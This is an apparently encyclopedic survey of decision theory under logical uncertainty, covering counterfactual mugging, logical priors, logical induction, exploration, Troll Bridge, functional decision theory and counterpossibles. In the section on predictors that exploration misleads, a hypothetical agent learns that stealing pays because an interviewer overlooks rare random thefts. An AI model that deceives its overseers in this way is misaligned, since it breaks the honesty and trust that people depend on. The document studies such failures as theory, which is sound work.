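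Dai asked what the agent should do if, before it could compute the digit, someone offered to turn it into an agent that would hand over control. Accepting is clearly better by the agent's beliefs at that time. The commenter changed his mind several times and finally said he didn't know how to make decisions in such problems. He was troubled that learning the digit made the agent worse off whatever the digit was.

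A related objection is that calculation and observation give an agent different kinds of information. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns which of several possible worlds it is in, and its plan can still benefit a copy of it in another. If it works out that a digit is even, it learns that the world with the odd digit was never possible. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concluded that the agent shouldn't pay. Another critic pointed out that with larger stakes, an AI that kept planning under its old uncertainty could win a great prize in a logically impossible world and destroy humanity in the real one.

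This objection weakens if the predictor draws the position in pi at random. Some real games then have an odd digit, and an agent that pays when the digit is even averages about $4,950 across all games. An agent considering a single fixed position can argue similarly that about half of all such digits are odd, so paying does well across the whole class of games. One participant objected that this brings in other people's games, since the agent faces only one digit, and if that digit is even, paying never earns anyone $10,000.

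A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* noticed that a predictor who already knew some digits of pi could pick an even one whenever it wanted $100. The reply was that the predictor in the game runs it regardless of the digit. A coin toss guarantees that the predictor didn't choose the outcome, but a logical coin doesn't. An agent that plans as if it didn't know the digits of pi can still have beliefs about predictors, so it should refuse to pay if it starts out believing that the predictor picks even digits more than about 99% of the time.

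### Must the impossible case have an answer?

Several readers thought the game with a logical coin made no sense. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to know whether the agent would have paid after verifying that the digit was even, but no correct verification could give that result. The predictor could tell the agent falsely that the digit was even and observe its response, but that would be a different game.

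From the false supposition that the digit is even, one can prove both that the agent pays and that it doesn't. A reply in the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggests that the predictor can accept the conclusion with the shorter proof. If the agent's program says to pay when asked, the proof that it pays can be short, while proving that it doesn't pay requires computing the digit and deriving a contradiction from the supposition.

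Another participant asked why an agent should suffer if the digit had a proof so short that no statement about the agent had a shorter one. The proposer answered that perhaps a fact should count as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. Before the game, an agent would have had no reason to commit to paying if the "coin" was 1 = 1, because it would already have known how that coin would land. On this view, an agent is bound only by commitments it would have had reason to make while it was ignorant of the fact. But its designer may have been ignorant of facts the agent always knew, so this doesn't determine whose beliefs to use. One commenter worried that two UDT agents might fail to cooperate merely because their designers had fixed their beliefs at different moments.

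### Beliefs about theories that may be contradictory

An agent that is to keep its early uncertainty about mathematics needs a way to represent it. Ordinary probability theory makes this awkward, because anyone certain of the axioms of arithmetic should also be certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of pi. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) proposes a "logical prior" that spreads probability over mathematical theories, some of which are contradictory in ways that the agent's creators had not discovered. For example, one theory might be Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and another might be Peano arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd", even though one of the two must be inconsistent.

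The post credits most of the ideas to its author and Paul Christiano, who wanted an agent that would pay in counterfactual mugging but would still compute the digit if offered an ordinary bet. They first tried building theories one axiom at a time. At each step they chose at random between a statement and its negation, checking only that no short proof led to a contradiction. Sometimes the statement and its negation both led to a contradiction, so the process could not continue.

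The second attempt scored each complete theory by the share of consistency tests it passed. "If *A*, then *B*" counted as true when the best theory containing both *A* and *B* scored as well as the best one containing *A*. But under this definition, Peano arithmetic implied both that it was consistent and that it was inconsistent, because either claim can be added without producing a contradiction.

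The third attempt worked better. Within each theory, the agent samples valid proofs at random, with shorter proofs more likely. Among the sampled proofs that derive some payoff from an action, the share that derive a particular payoff is the probability that the action yields it. For each action, these probabilities add up to 1, even if the agent won't take that action. Spurious proofs that simulate the whole agent are usually long, so they are rarely sampled. If each extra symbol halves a proof's chance of selection, a proof that is 20 symbols longer is about a millionth as likely to be selected. But a spurious proof can also be shorter than a legitimate one, as the self-fulfilling proof showed.

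The agent then averages over theories according to the weights in its prior. At this stage it would still bet on a digit without computing it, because it considers only which answer to return. Letting it choose a program to run fixes this. In a bet on whether the digit is odd or even, a program that computes the digit before betting wins in both theories, while a fixed guess wins in only one. In counterfactual mugging, the agent does better with a program that pays when asked, because it gains $10,000 in the theory where the digit is odd and loses only $100 in the other. The post named the algorithm "UDT1.5" in case it turned out to be wrong.

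Dai's 2009 post suggested that an agent might have preferences over all mathematical structures. The 2013 notes extend these preferences to theories that no structure satisfies, though their author wasn't sure that the correct decision theory would work this way. People were still discussing how updateless an agent should be in August 2024, when *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* appeared.

UDT1.5 solves the problem only "given a suitable prior", and the agent's creators have to supply that prior. If they think odd and even are equally likely, their agent pays the $100. If they have already computed the digit and give "odd" a probability below 1/101, an agent with the same algorithm refuses to pay.

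## Can probabilities for mathematical statements do better than proofs?

An agent in Drescher's game needs to assign a probability of 0.1 to a distant digit of pi being zero, and it can't get that number from proofs. The 2013 notes on logical priors left that number to the agent's creators. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published an algorithm that computes probabilities for unproved statements and corrects them as it runs. These probabilities are good in the long run, but an agent using them still has to decide what to assume about its own choice.

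### A market in unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be just as certain of every digit of pi. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, ask for less. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

- A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems, day by day.
- Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day *n* is the reasoner's probability for the statement on that day.
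- Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. Each trader must work out its orders for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which unproved statements are true. One can calculate this value under every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never drop below some fixed floor but have no upper limit. A market that no such trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

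A logical inductor can't keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day and, once the theorem prover had published the proof, would gain 50 cents on every further share. Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose that "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. The inductor can't keep the prices of A and B at 20 and 30 cents, because at least one of the two is true, so ten shares of each would cost $5 but be worth at least $10.

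The market also has to price statements about itself, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the statement is true and traders should buy, and at any other price it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this deadlock by requiring each trader's orders to change gradually as prices change. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Each day the algorithm finds such prices for a combination of traders, adding more traders over time.

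The criterion has several useful consequences. If someone can quickly write down a series of theorems, a logical inductor eventually gives the *n*th theorem a probability close to 1 by day *n*, even if its proof is far too long to find by then. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them. If no quick method can pick out digits of pi that are more likely than the rest to be 7, the inductor eventually gives each distant digit about a 10% probability of being a 7. It also eventually assigns accurate probabilities to statements about its own current probabilities.

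All these properties concern the long run. A trader can win only a limited sum over a finite number of days, so a market with absurd prices for its first million days and sensible prices afterwards would still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, it doesn't select which questions to work on, and the known bounds on how quickly it becomes accurate are poor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task.

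### The full box again

The most direct way to choose with a logical inductor is to treat the agent's own action as one more uncertain statement. On observing *x*, the agent takes the action *a* that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_n[\,U \mid A = a,\ x\,]$$

where the expectation uses the prices of day *n*. This is evidential decision theory (EDT) with probabilities for mathematical facts.

Suppose that such an agent plays Drescher's game many times with digits it can't predict, and has learned to give each a probability of 0.1 of being zero. Let *q* be its probability that it would take only a full box B. Before it looks, there are four cases:

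| | Digit is zero | Digit is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| Would take only a full box B | 0.1*q*, box B empty | 0.9*q*, box B full |
| Would take both boxes | 0.1(1 − *q*), box B full | 0.9(1 − *q*), box B empty |

The sight of the million rules out the two cases with an empty box. Writing *E* for "the digit is zero", as before, the agent then has

$$P(E \mid \text{full, both}) = \frac{0.1(1-q)}{0.1(1-q) + 0} = 1$$

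$$P(E \mid \text{full, only B}) = \frac{0}{0 + 0.9q} = 0$$

for any *q* strictly between 0 and 1. The million is there either way, so the agent takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. Better probabilities for the digit can't prevent this, because the 0.1 cancels out of both fractions.

The probabilities do help an agent that compares whole policies before it looks. Each row of the table gives the digit the same one-in-ten chance of being zero, so the agent can compare the policies, which a proof-based agent couldn't do, and it chooses to take only a full box.

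### Actions the agent never takes

Even when there is nothing to observe, an agent that is certain it won't do *A* faces a different problem. It can't calculate the probability of *B* given *A*, which is *P*(*B* and *A*) divided by *P*(*A*), because it would have to divide zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out that knowing one's own behaviour leads directly to this error. A logical inductor rarely assigns *A* a probability of exactly zero in time to cause the error, but a very small probability is nearly as bad.

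Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill habitually takes the $5. The price of "the agent takes the $10" has fallen to 0.0001, and the price of "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" is 0.00008. The agent concludes that taking the $10 would give it an 80% chance of getting nothing, so it values the $10 bill at $2 and keeps taking the $5. Traders will eventually push the second price towards zero, but the first is falling towards zero as well, and the criterion doesn't control their ratio.

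The usual remedy, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration, is to have the agent occasionally act at random. If the agent picks a bill at random in 1% of games, it takes the $10 at least once in 200 games on average. It finds that the bill is worth $10, and traders can profit from any price that implies otherwise. Once the agent has switched to the $10, exploration costs it an average of 2.5 cents a game, because it takes the $5 once in 200 games.

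The agent mustn't be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat the games where it doesn't explore as a separate case and ignore what exploring had taught it. A logical inductor can make exploration unpredictable without a source of randomness. The agent explores whenever a statement of the form "the price of this statement is below 1%" turns out to be true, and the inductor can do no better than keep that price near 1%. According to a reply in the comments on *What would I do*, a post about simple algorithms that predict themselves, letting the exploration rate go to zero at any quickly computable rate won't work.

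### Predictors that exploration misleads

An agent that explores learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. The interviewer may overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random act, or may not think it worth punishing, so the exploring agent learns that stealing is profitable. If it then made stealing its policy, the interviewer would see that in the code and reject the agent.

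Agent Simulates Predictor goes wrong in a similar way. The predictor there reasons about the agent in general terms, so it can foresee the agent's normal choice but not the rounds in which it explores. These are the payoffs the agent meets with:

| Agent's normal choice | Box B | Payoff when it takes one box | Payoff when it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
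| Both boxes | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |

Whatever it normally does, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. An agent that started out taking one box would learn to take both, and the predictor would then start leaving box B empty. If the agent later explored by taking only box B, it would find nothing there and so would keep taking both.

A perfect predictor causes another kind of problem if the agent explores by the rule "if you are too sure of what you will do, do something else", which is meant to keep its beliefs sensible. In the ordinary transparent-boxes game, the agent sees a full box only when it will take that box alone. If it kept seeing full boxes, it would become nearly certain of taking one box, and the rule would then make it take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty, so after a limited number of full boxes, the agent finds only empty ones.

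### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's post *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a game in which such rules do more damage. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as a fault in its logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. For a proof-based agent, the world is

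```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        return -10 if inconsistent(PA) else 10
    return 0
```

where `inconsistent(PA)` is true if Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction. The agent takes the action with the highest proved payoff, and stays where it is if it finds no useful proof. This is the kind of agent that correctly takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

Let *P* be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Peano arithmetic can reason as follows:

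1. Suppose *P* is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can easily prove that staying yields 0, so it crosses only if it has a proof that crossing yields 10, or at least 0.
3. Peano arithmetic then proves two different payoffs for crossing. It can also verify that the agent crosses, by following the program, so it proves a contradiction.
4. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
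5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10, which is what *P* states. So if *P* is provable, *P* is true.

By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable. The agent finds the proof and stays off the bridge.

Demski finds it crazy that the agent is certain the bridge would explode. The agent reasons as though crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, much as the agent in Drescher's game reasons as though taking both boxes would make a digit zero. Demski doesn't object to the refusal itself, since by Gödel's theorem an agent with consistent axioms could never prove that the bridge was safe.

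An agent that uses probabilities should be able to take a calculated risk. If it thought there was a 1% chance that its logic was faulty, the expected payoff of crossing would be 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's probabilistic agent gives zero probability to anything it can refute. To avoid dividing by zero, it takes any action it gives zero probability, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it gave crossing zero probability.

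The derivation hardly changes. Suppose it is provable that crossing yields −10, and that the agent crosses. Its expected payoff for crossing is −10, less than it gets by staying, so it can only have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of zero. The troll then blows up the bridge, so the payoff is −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays off the bridge. It would do so even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only a millionth of a point, because it never weighs the risk.

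Exploration doesn't help the agent, because crossing at random is also crossing for a dumb reason, which the troll can punish. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, before it finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing. A simple learner that doesn't reason about its own program can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic enough.

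An agent without exploration or a rule for zero-probability actions may reject a good action only because it doesn't take that action. But if designers add either one, a troll can single out that part of the agent.

### Whether the agent is being foolish

One reader thought the proof-based agent was perfectly sane not to cross. The reader argued that the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore that its own logic was consistent. But a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

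Demski replied with an example from chess. A player can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that poor players bungle a checkmate in four, so she would bungle this one and should play something else. The reader answered that this could be sensible for a player whose skill varied from day to day, and Demski agreed that a dumb-looking move can be a good reason to expect more mistakes. He still rejected the inference when the expected mistakes are the only reason for thinking the move dumb. He allowed that the proof-based agent might have an independent reason to stay, since it never takes risks and can't prove that crossing is safe, but the probabilistic agent has no such reason.

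Another commenter thought the agent's reasoning was right only for an observer. Someone who knows the program and sees the agent step onto the bridge should conclude that its logic is broken and expect an explosion. But while deciding, the agent should consider only what its action would cause. Demski agreed. In his post, he compares the game to the smoking lesion problem. In both, a hidden fault leads to an act and to a disaster, and the agent avoids the act because it would be evidence of the fault. He now thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion" because he is generally not satisfied with how the original problem is set up.

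Some defenders of proof-based agents call the game unfair. Some trolls certainly are unfair, such as the one Demski describes in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), which blows up the bridge under any learner that crosses without a record of earlier safe crossings. No learner can ever build up that record, so every learner fails, even if it reasons well. In the original game, by contrast, there is a strong sense that the agent could just cross. Demski also notes there that an agent whose logical reasoning is somewhat loose may happen to avoid the proof.

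### Scoring an agent by its counterfactuals

One could look for agents that succeed and keep whatever counterfactuals they use, instead of defining good counterfactuals first. In one proposed test, the agent receives an accurate description of its own statistical behaviour and an observation that may reveal whether it is about to explore. It states a probability distribution over payoffs for each available action. The test usually chooses the action with the highest stated average payoff, but occasionally explores by choosing one at random. An agent does well if its average payoff is high and its stated distribution is accurate for the action taken.

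Evaluating an agent requires measuring both the accuracy of its predictions and its payoff. Suppose an agent expects $5 from taking a $5 bill and nothing from taking a $10 bill. It takes the $5 and gets what it predicted. It never tests its false belief about the $10 bill, so the mistake shows up only in its low payoff.

An agent can do fairly well by ignoring the observation and using ordinary conditional probabilities, which exploration keeps well defined. If it uses the observation, it may learn that it isn't going to explore, and then it has to divide by zero again. The proposer hoped that finding an agent that did well on this problem would teach us how to form good counterfactuals, and left the search for later. A commenter considered exploration a hack in any case, because trying several slot machines provides information for later rounds, and a single decision has none. He thought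 an agent's ordinary uncertainty about its decision while it was still thinking ought to be enough.

### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) doesn't define rewards for options the agent doesn't choose. The agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round *t*, it chooses an option, estimates that option's reward *e*ₜ on a scale from 0 to 1, and receives a reward *r*ₜ.

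The agent considers a collection of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward *h*ₜ for following the recommendation. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent rational if it meets two conditions:

- On average and in the long run, its own estimates are no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends, and the hypothesis must do badly enough to deserve rejection. In symbols, if *M* is the set of rounds in which the agent tests it, the total of *r*ₜ − *h*ₜ over *M* must fall without limit.

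An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its savings. The winner pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance whose total grows without limit over time, so even one with a bad record eventually gets another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it judges.

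The adversarial offer shows the benefit of leaving untaken options out of the theory. One option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both payoffs would always prefer the option it wasn't going to choose, which is a contradiction. But a hypothesis that recommends the first option and predicts a payoff of 1/2 is always correct. The agent can reject it only finitely often, so it ends up taking 1/2 in nearly every round. The other option would have paid 1 in those rounds, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis because the agent never receives that payoff.

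The same method yields sensible bets on the digits of pi. Suppose the agent can take either a fixed amount or the value of a distant binary digit of pi (0 or 1). If it can't predict the digits, it learns to choose the fixed amount when that amount is above 1/2 and the digit when the amount is below 1/2. It also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and Oesterheld and colleagues report that their agents generally make the same choices as EDT.

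Siding with EDT loses money in Drescher's game. A hypothesis can recommend taking both boxes whenever box B is full and promise the reward that corresponds to $1,001,000. This promise always holds, so the agent learns to take both boxes when B is full. It then finds the million only when the digit is zero, and averages about $101,000 instead of $900,100. The criterion doesn't count this loss, because it requires only the best reward in the present round and ignores how a choice affects which problems the agent will face.

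Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. More generally, they can come arbitrarily close to any outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee for itself. The theorem shows only that such outcomes are possible. As with logical induction, the theory's guarantees hold only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues also considered maximizing expected payoff using a logical inductor's probabilities, but this fails unless the agent randomizes, which they don't think rationality should require.

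### Evidential and causal theories over mathematical facts

A causal theory might do better with the same probabilities. One way to build such a theory is to have the agent learn about causes by experiment. An agent is evidential if it judges an action by what it expects given that it takes the action, and experimental if it also conditions on taking the action while exploring. Conditioning on exploration is meant to remove misleading correlations, as randomization does in a medical trial.

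In Newcomb's problem the two agents behave alike. If the predictor knows exactly what the agent will do, including when it will explore, each agent finds that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so each takes one. If the predictor instead knows only as much as the agent does, and fills box B with probability *p*, the agent's own probability that it will take one box, then taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 more. Both agents already know *p*, so they learn nothing more about the box from their choice, and each takes both boxes. If they explore in 1% of games, *p* falls to 0.005 and they average just under $6,000.

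They also agree about the letter concerning termites. If the blackmailer foresees every choice, then after receiving a letter, an agent that explores by paying always turns out to have a sound house, and one that explores by refusing always has termites. The experimental agent concludes that paying prevents termites, and pays just as the evidential agent does. (If termites are rarer than exploration, and the agent explores by acting against any choice it is too sure of, it may refuse instead. It does so because it is convinced that it is about to pay.)

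These agreements arise because an agent that knows its own tendencies has already accounted for most of what its choice could reveal, as in the tickle defence of EDT. Only something with better information about the choice than the agent has can still correlate with it, and in an experiment that correlation will show up as an effect of the choice. Some people therefore doubt that EDT with logical uncertainty differs from a causal theory over mathematical facts. One of them tried to construct a counterexample in which a law of physics influences both an agent's decision to chew gum and the number of planets, but he thought it failed because the correlation should disappear once the agent accounts for what it knows about its own thinking. The evidential and experimental agents have been proved to converge only in the uninteresting case where each action has its own fixed payoff.

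Drescher's game separates EDT from one kind of causal theory. If an agent is given a graph with arrows from the simulation and the digit to the box, and sets its own output in that graph, it treats the digit as unaffected by its choice. But an agent that learns the graph from experiments, and has seen a full box, finds that the digit is zero whenever it explores by taking both, so it would draw an arrow from its choice to the digit. These experiments are misleading because the agent counts only games with a full box. If it picked a policy at random before looking and recorded the digit in every game, it would find zeros in a tenth of the games under each policy.

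So whether the two theories differ depends on where the causal agent gets its graph. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suggested adding an order to logic that specifies which statements make others true. The agent would then accept a proof about its payoff only if the proof never went against that order. It would decide whether to cross the bridge without supposing that its choice could affect arithmetic. The commenter didn't say how to find the order, and Yudkowsky left the same gap when he proposed a directed graph of mathematical facts.

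### Predicting one's own later choices

An agent also has to predict its own behaviour when it considers rewriting its program or handing its work to a successor. Earlier research required the agent to prove that its actions would meet some standard, and ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that these obstacles don't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but didn't show that such agents would keep their properties over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected payoff, and studies several versions of updateless decision theory.

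## Is there a fact about what would follow if a function returned something else?

To compare its options, an agent has to consider outputs that its program doesn't give. It may set them in a graph, search for proofs about them or assign probabilities to them, but each method either needs someone to supply the consequences beforehand or goes wrong in some game. Perhaps nobody has found the right method yet, or perhaps there is no fact about what would follow from an output that a function never gives. Philosophers disagree about this, and some have met a similar difficulty with the laws of nature.

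### Why an impossible "if" gives no guidance

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the standard account of conditionals such as "if she had struck the match, it would have lit". It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Among the worlds where she strikes the match, we look at those most like the actual one. The conditional is true if the match lights in all of them.

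When the "if" part of a conditional is impossible, there are no possible worlds where it is true, and so none where the conditional fails. Every such conditional, called a counterpossible, is therefore true. Suppose an agent's function returns 5. Then it is true that if the function had returned 6, the agent would have won a million dollars, and also true that if the function had returned 6, the agent would have won nothing.

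Being unsure what its function returns doesn't help the agent much. Suppose it is 90% sure that the answer is "one box". Then it must be at least 90% sure of every statement that begins "if my function returned 'both boxes'", because all of them are true if the function returns "one box". So it gives a probability of at least 0.9 to the statement that box B would be full if its function returned "both boxes", and at least 0.9 to the statement that the box would be empty. These probabilities add up to at least 1.8, so the agent can't use them to calculate an expected payoff.

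Functional decision theory (FDT) relies on suppositions about what would follow if a function returned something else, and its defenders admit that they have no general account of them. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares calling this the main drawback of FDT relative to causal decision theory (CDT). Yudkowsky and Soares also argued that CDT is no better off, since a CDT agent has to imagine its act changing while its decision function stays the same.

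Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), rejects that comparison. When we ask what would happen if someone took one box, he says, we imagine that her decision function chose one box too. His post includes complaints from the report he wrote when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. Three of them concern FDT's impossible suppositions:

- Mathematicians already reason from impossible suppositions when they prove something by contradiction. They suppose that there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If FDT's suppositions work this way, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
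- An agent that supposes a different output presumably remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms imply that the function does not return that output. The agent is then certain of some statements and also certain that one of their consequences is false, which breaks the rules of probability.
- Suppose that FDT really gives one answer in problem P and another in problem Q. When the agent supposes a different answer in P, may it keep the answer in Q? If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different kind of problem.

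### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't instead use the ordinary supposition "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." Some possible agents choose A, so the standard account can handle this supposition. The agent would have to stop being certain that it follows FDT, but Schwarz doesn't see why that would matter.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected imagining the agent with a different program, because the predictor had studied the program the agent actually has. This is a good objection to imagining that someone swaps the program at the last minute. It is weaker against Schwarz's proposal, because an agent that supposes it was always a different kind of agent can also suppose that the predictor studied that kind.

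In Drescher's game, the proposal seems to give the right answer. The digits of pi are the same in every possible world, so being a different kind of agent can't change them. If the agent supposes it is the kind that takes both boxes, the simulation changes, the digit stays the same, and box B is probably empty. The agent therefore takes only box B.

But the agent doesn't know the digit, so it can't tell which worlds are possible. For all it knows, there is a possible world in which the digit is zero and it takes both boxes with box B full. If it asks what it should believe on learning that it is a two-boxer, it will infer from the full box that the digit is zero, and Drescher's problem returns. To avoid this, it has to hold fixed its probability that the digit is zero, and it should use its initial 0.1, since seeing the full box may already have changed its probability. Schwarz's supposition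 is coherent, but an agent that is unsure about mathematics still needs something like the proof-only rule as well.

The substitute also treats copies differently from predictors. Schwarz describes a prisoner's dilemma in which Twinky and her clone can each stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect). Under FDT, Twinky should stay silent because her clone uses the same function. But if she supposes only that she is the kind of person who stays silent, it doesn't follow that her clone is too. To conclude that, she would also have to suppose that whatever made them alike had been different.

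Schwarz's own objection to FDT shows why someone might not want that. In his example, a man knows that having children would make his life miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have children, because if it advised against it, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. If he supposed only that he himself is the kind of person who has no children, his father's choice would stay fixed, and he could avoid the misery. But the father and the clone both run the agent's function, so they have the same relation to the agent. Anyone who wants the clone's choice to vary and the father's to stay fixed needs a further reason to treat them differently.

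### Which function is "my function"?

Kocurek makes a similar proposal by distinguishing two readings of "my decision algorithm". Suppose the winning number in a lottery is 7. The number 7 could not have been even, but the winning number could have been, because another number could have won. Similarly, on the *de re* reading, "my decision algorithm" refers to the particular function an agent uses, which could not have returned anything else. On the *de dicto* reading, it refers to whichever function the agent uses, and the agent could have used one that returned something else.

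Kocurek argues that the *de dicto* reading gives FDT's defenders most of what they want. An agent using this reading still takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. But neither case involves a copy, so neither tests for the weakness that Twinky's clone reveals.

The *de dicto* reading doesn't help an agent that is certain which function it uses and would stay certain even when supposing a different output. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness, and under it the two readings are equivalent. People rarely meet it because they don't know their own decision procedures in such detail, though someone might come close after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. An artificial agent that can read its source code might meet it fully. Researchers developed FDT with such agents in mind, so the agents it was built for are the ones most likely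 to need the impossible supposition.

Kocurek offers a partial answer. Philosophers have several accounts on which some counterpossibles are false. One adds impossible worlds to the possible ones and ranks them all by closeness. Another adds mathematical facts to causal models, much as Yudkowsky's directed graph of mathematical facts was meant to do. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. To suppose that `choose()` returns "both boxes", the agent looks for ways of interpreting the terms in that sentence that make it true, then checks what else is true under those interpretations.

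This view also gives him a reply to Schwarz's worry about probability. When we describe someone who reasons by unusual logical rules, we have to separate what she means by "not" and "or" from what we mean. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept every statement of the form "A or not A". We can say that such a logician gives "A or not A", as she understands it, a probability below 1, while our own probabilities for what she believes obey the usual rules. The same separation lets us consistently describe an agent that supposes a contradiction.

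That makes the probabilities legitimate, but the agent still has to find them. Kocurek says that only some reinterpretations are reasonable, and which ones depends on context. In Drescher's game, an agent looking at a full box could reinterpret `choose()` and let the box be empty, or reinterpret "the digit" as well and keep the box full. The method doesn't favour either. Kocurek accepts that this problem remains, and suggests that designers might train artificial agents to find the dependences that work best in typical situations.

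### Bets on the past and the laws

Physical determinism raises the same problem without any mathematics. If the laws of nature and the state of the world yesterday together determine what someone will do today, her act is evidence about both, although she can't affect either.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed built bets on this fact. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses one in which a woman is certain of determinism and has to decide whether to raise her arm:

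| | Past and laws rule out raising the arm | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep it down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she raises her arm, the past and the laws didn't rule that out, and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, they did rule out raising it, and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think she should obviously keep it down. But in the usual version of CDT, she gives the left-hand column, where the past and the laws rule out raising her arm, the same probability *p* whatever she does. Raising her arm is then worth 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11*p* − 10, so under CDT she should raise it.

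In Ahmed's bet, evidential decision theory (EDT) gives the intuitive answer, whereas in Drescher's game it gave what Drescher thought was plainly the wrong one. The cases differ because an agent in Drescher's game can suppose that it takes both boxes while the digit stays non-zero, since the box can then be empty, but the woman in Ahmed's bet can't suppose that she raises her arm while the past and the laws rule it out, since nothing else can change.

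So what would have been different if she had raised it? Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, sets out the difficulty as four plausible claims about someone who chose *a* in a deterministic world:

1. If she hadn't chosen *a*, no law of nature would have been violated.
2. If she hadn't chosen *a*, the universe would have started in the same state.
3. If she hadn't chosen *a*, something that is actually true would have been false.
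4. If two things would each follow from a supposition, so would anything that the two together guarantee.

They can't all be true. The laws and the starting state together guarantee every truth, including that she chose *a*. So by claims 1, 2 and 4, every truth would still have been true if she hadn't chosen *a*, which contradicts claim 3. Lewis gave up claim 1 and held that a small miracle would have occurred just before the different choice. Cian Dorr gives up claim 2 and holds that the universe would have started differently.

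Gallow shows that a CDT agent gives up money whether she agrees with Lewis or with Dorr. Suppose she agrees with Lewis and is certain there are no miracles. Bet *a* pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet *b* pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. If she takes *a*, she thinks she would have won $11 with *b*, because taking *b* would have required a miracle. If she takes *b*, she thinks she would have won nothing with *a*. She therefore prefers *b* in both cases, though she is certain it will pay only $1. An agent who agrees with Dorr makes the same mistake when the bet concerns the starting state of the universe.

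Gallow proposes an account of conditionals that keeps the first two claims. Giving up claim 3 would mean that nothing depends on anyone's choice, so the account drops the claim about combining consequences instead. The agent can then say that there would have been no miracle and, separately, that the past would have been the same, and can take bet *a* each time.

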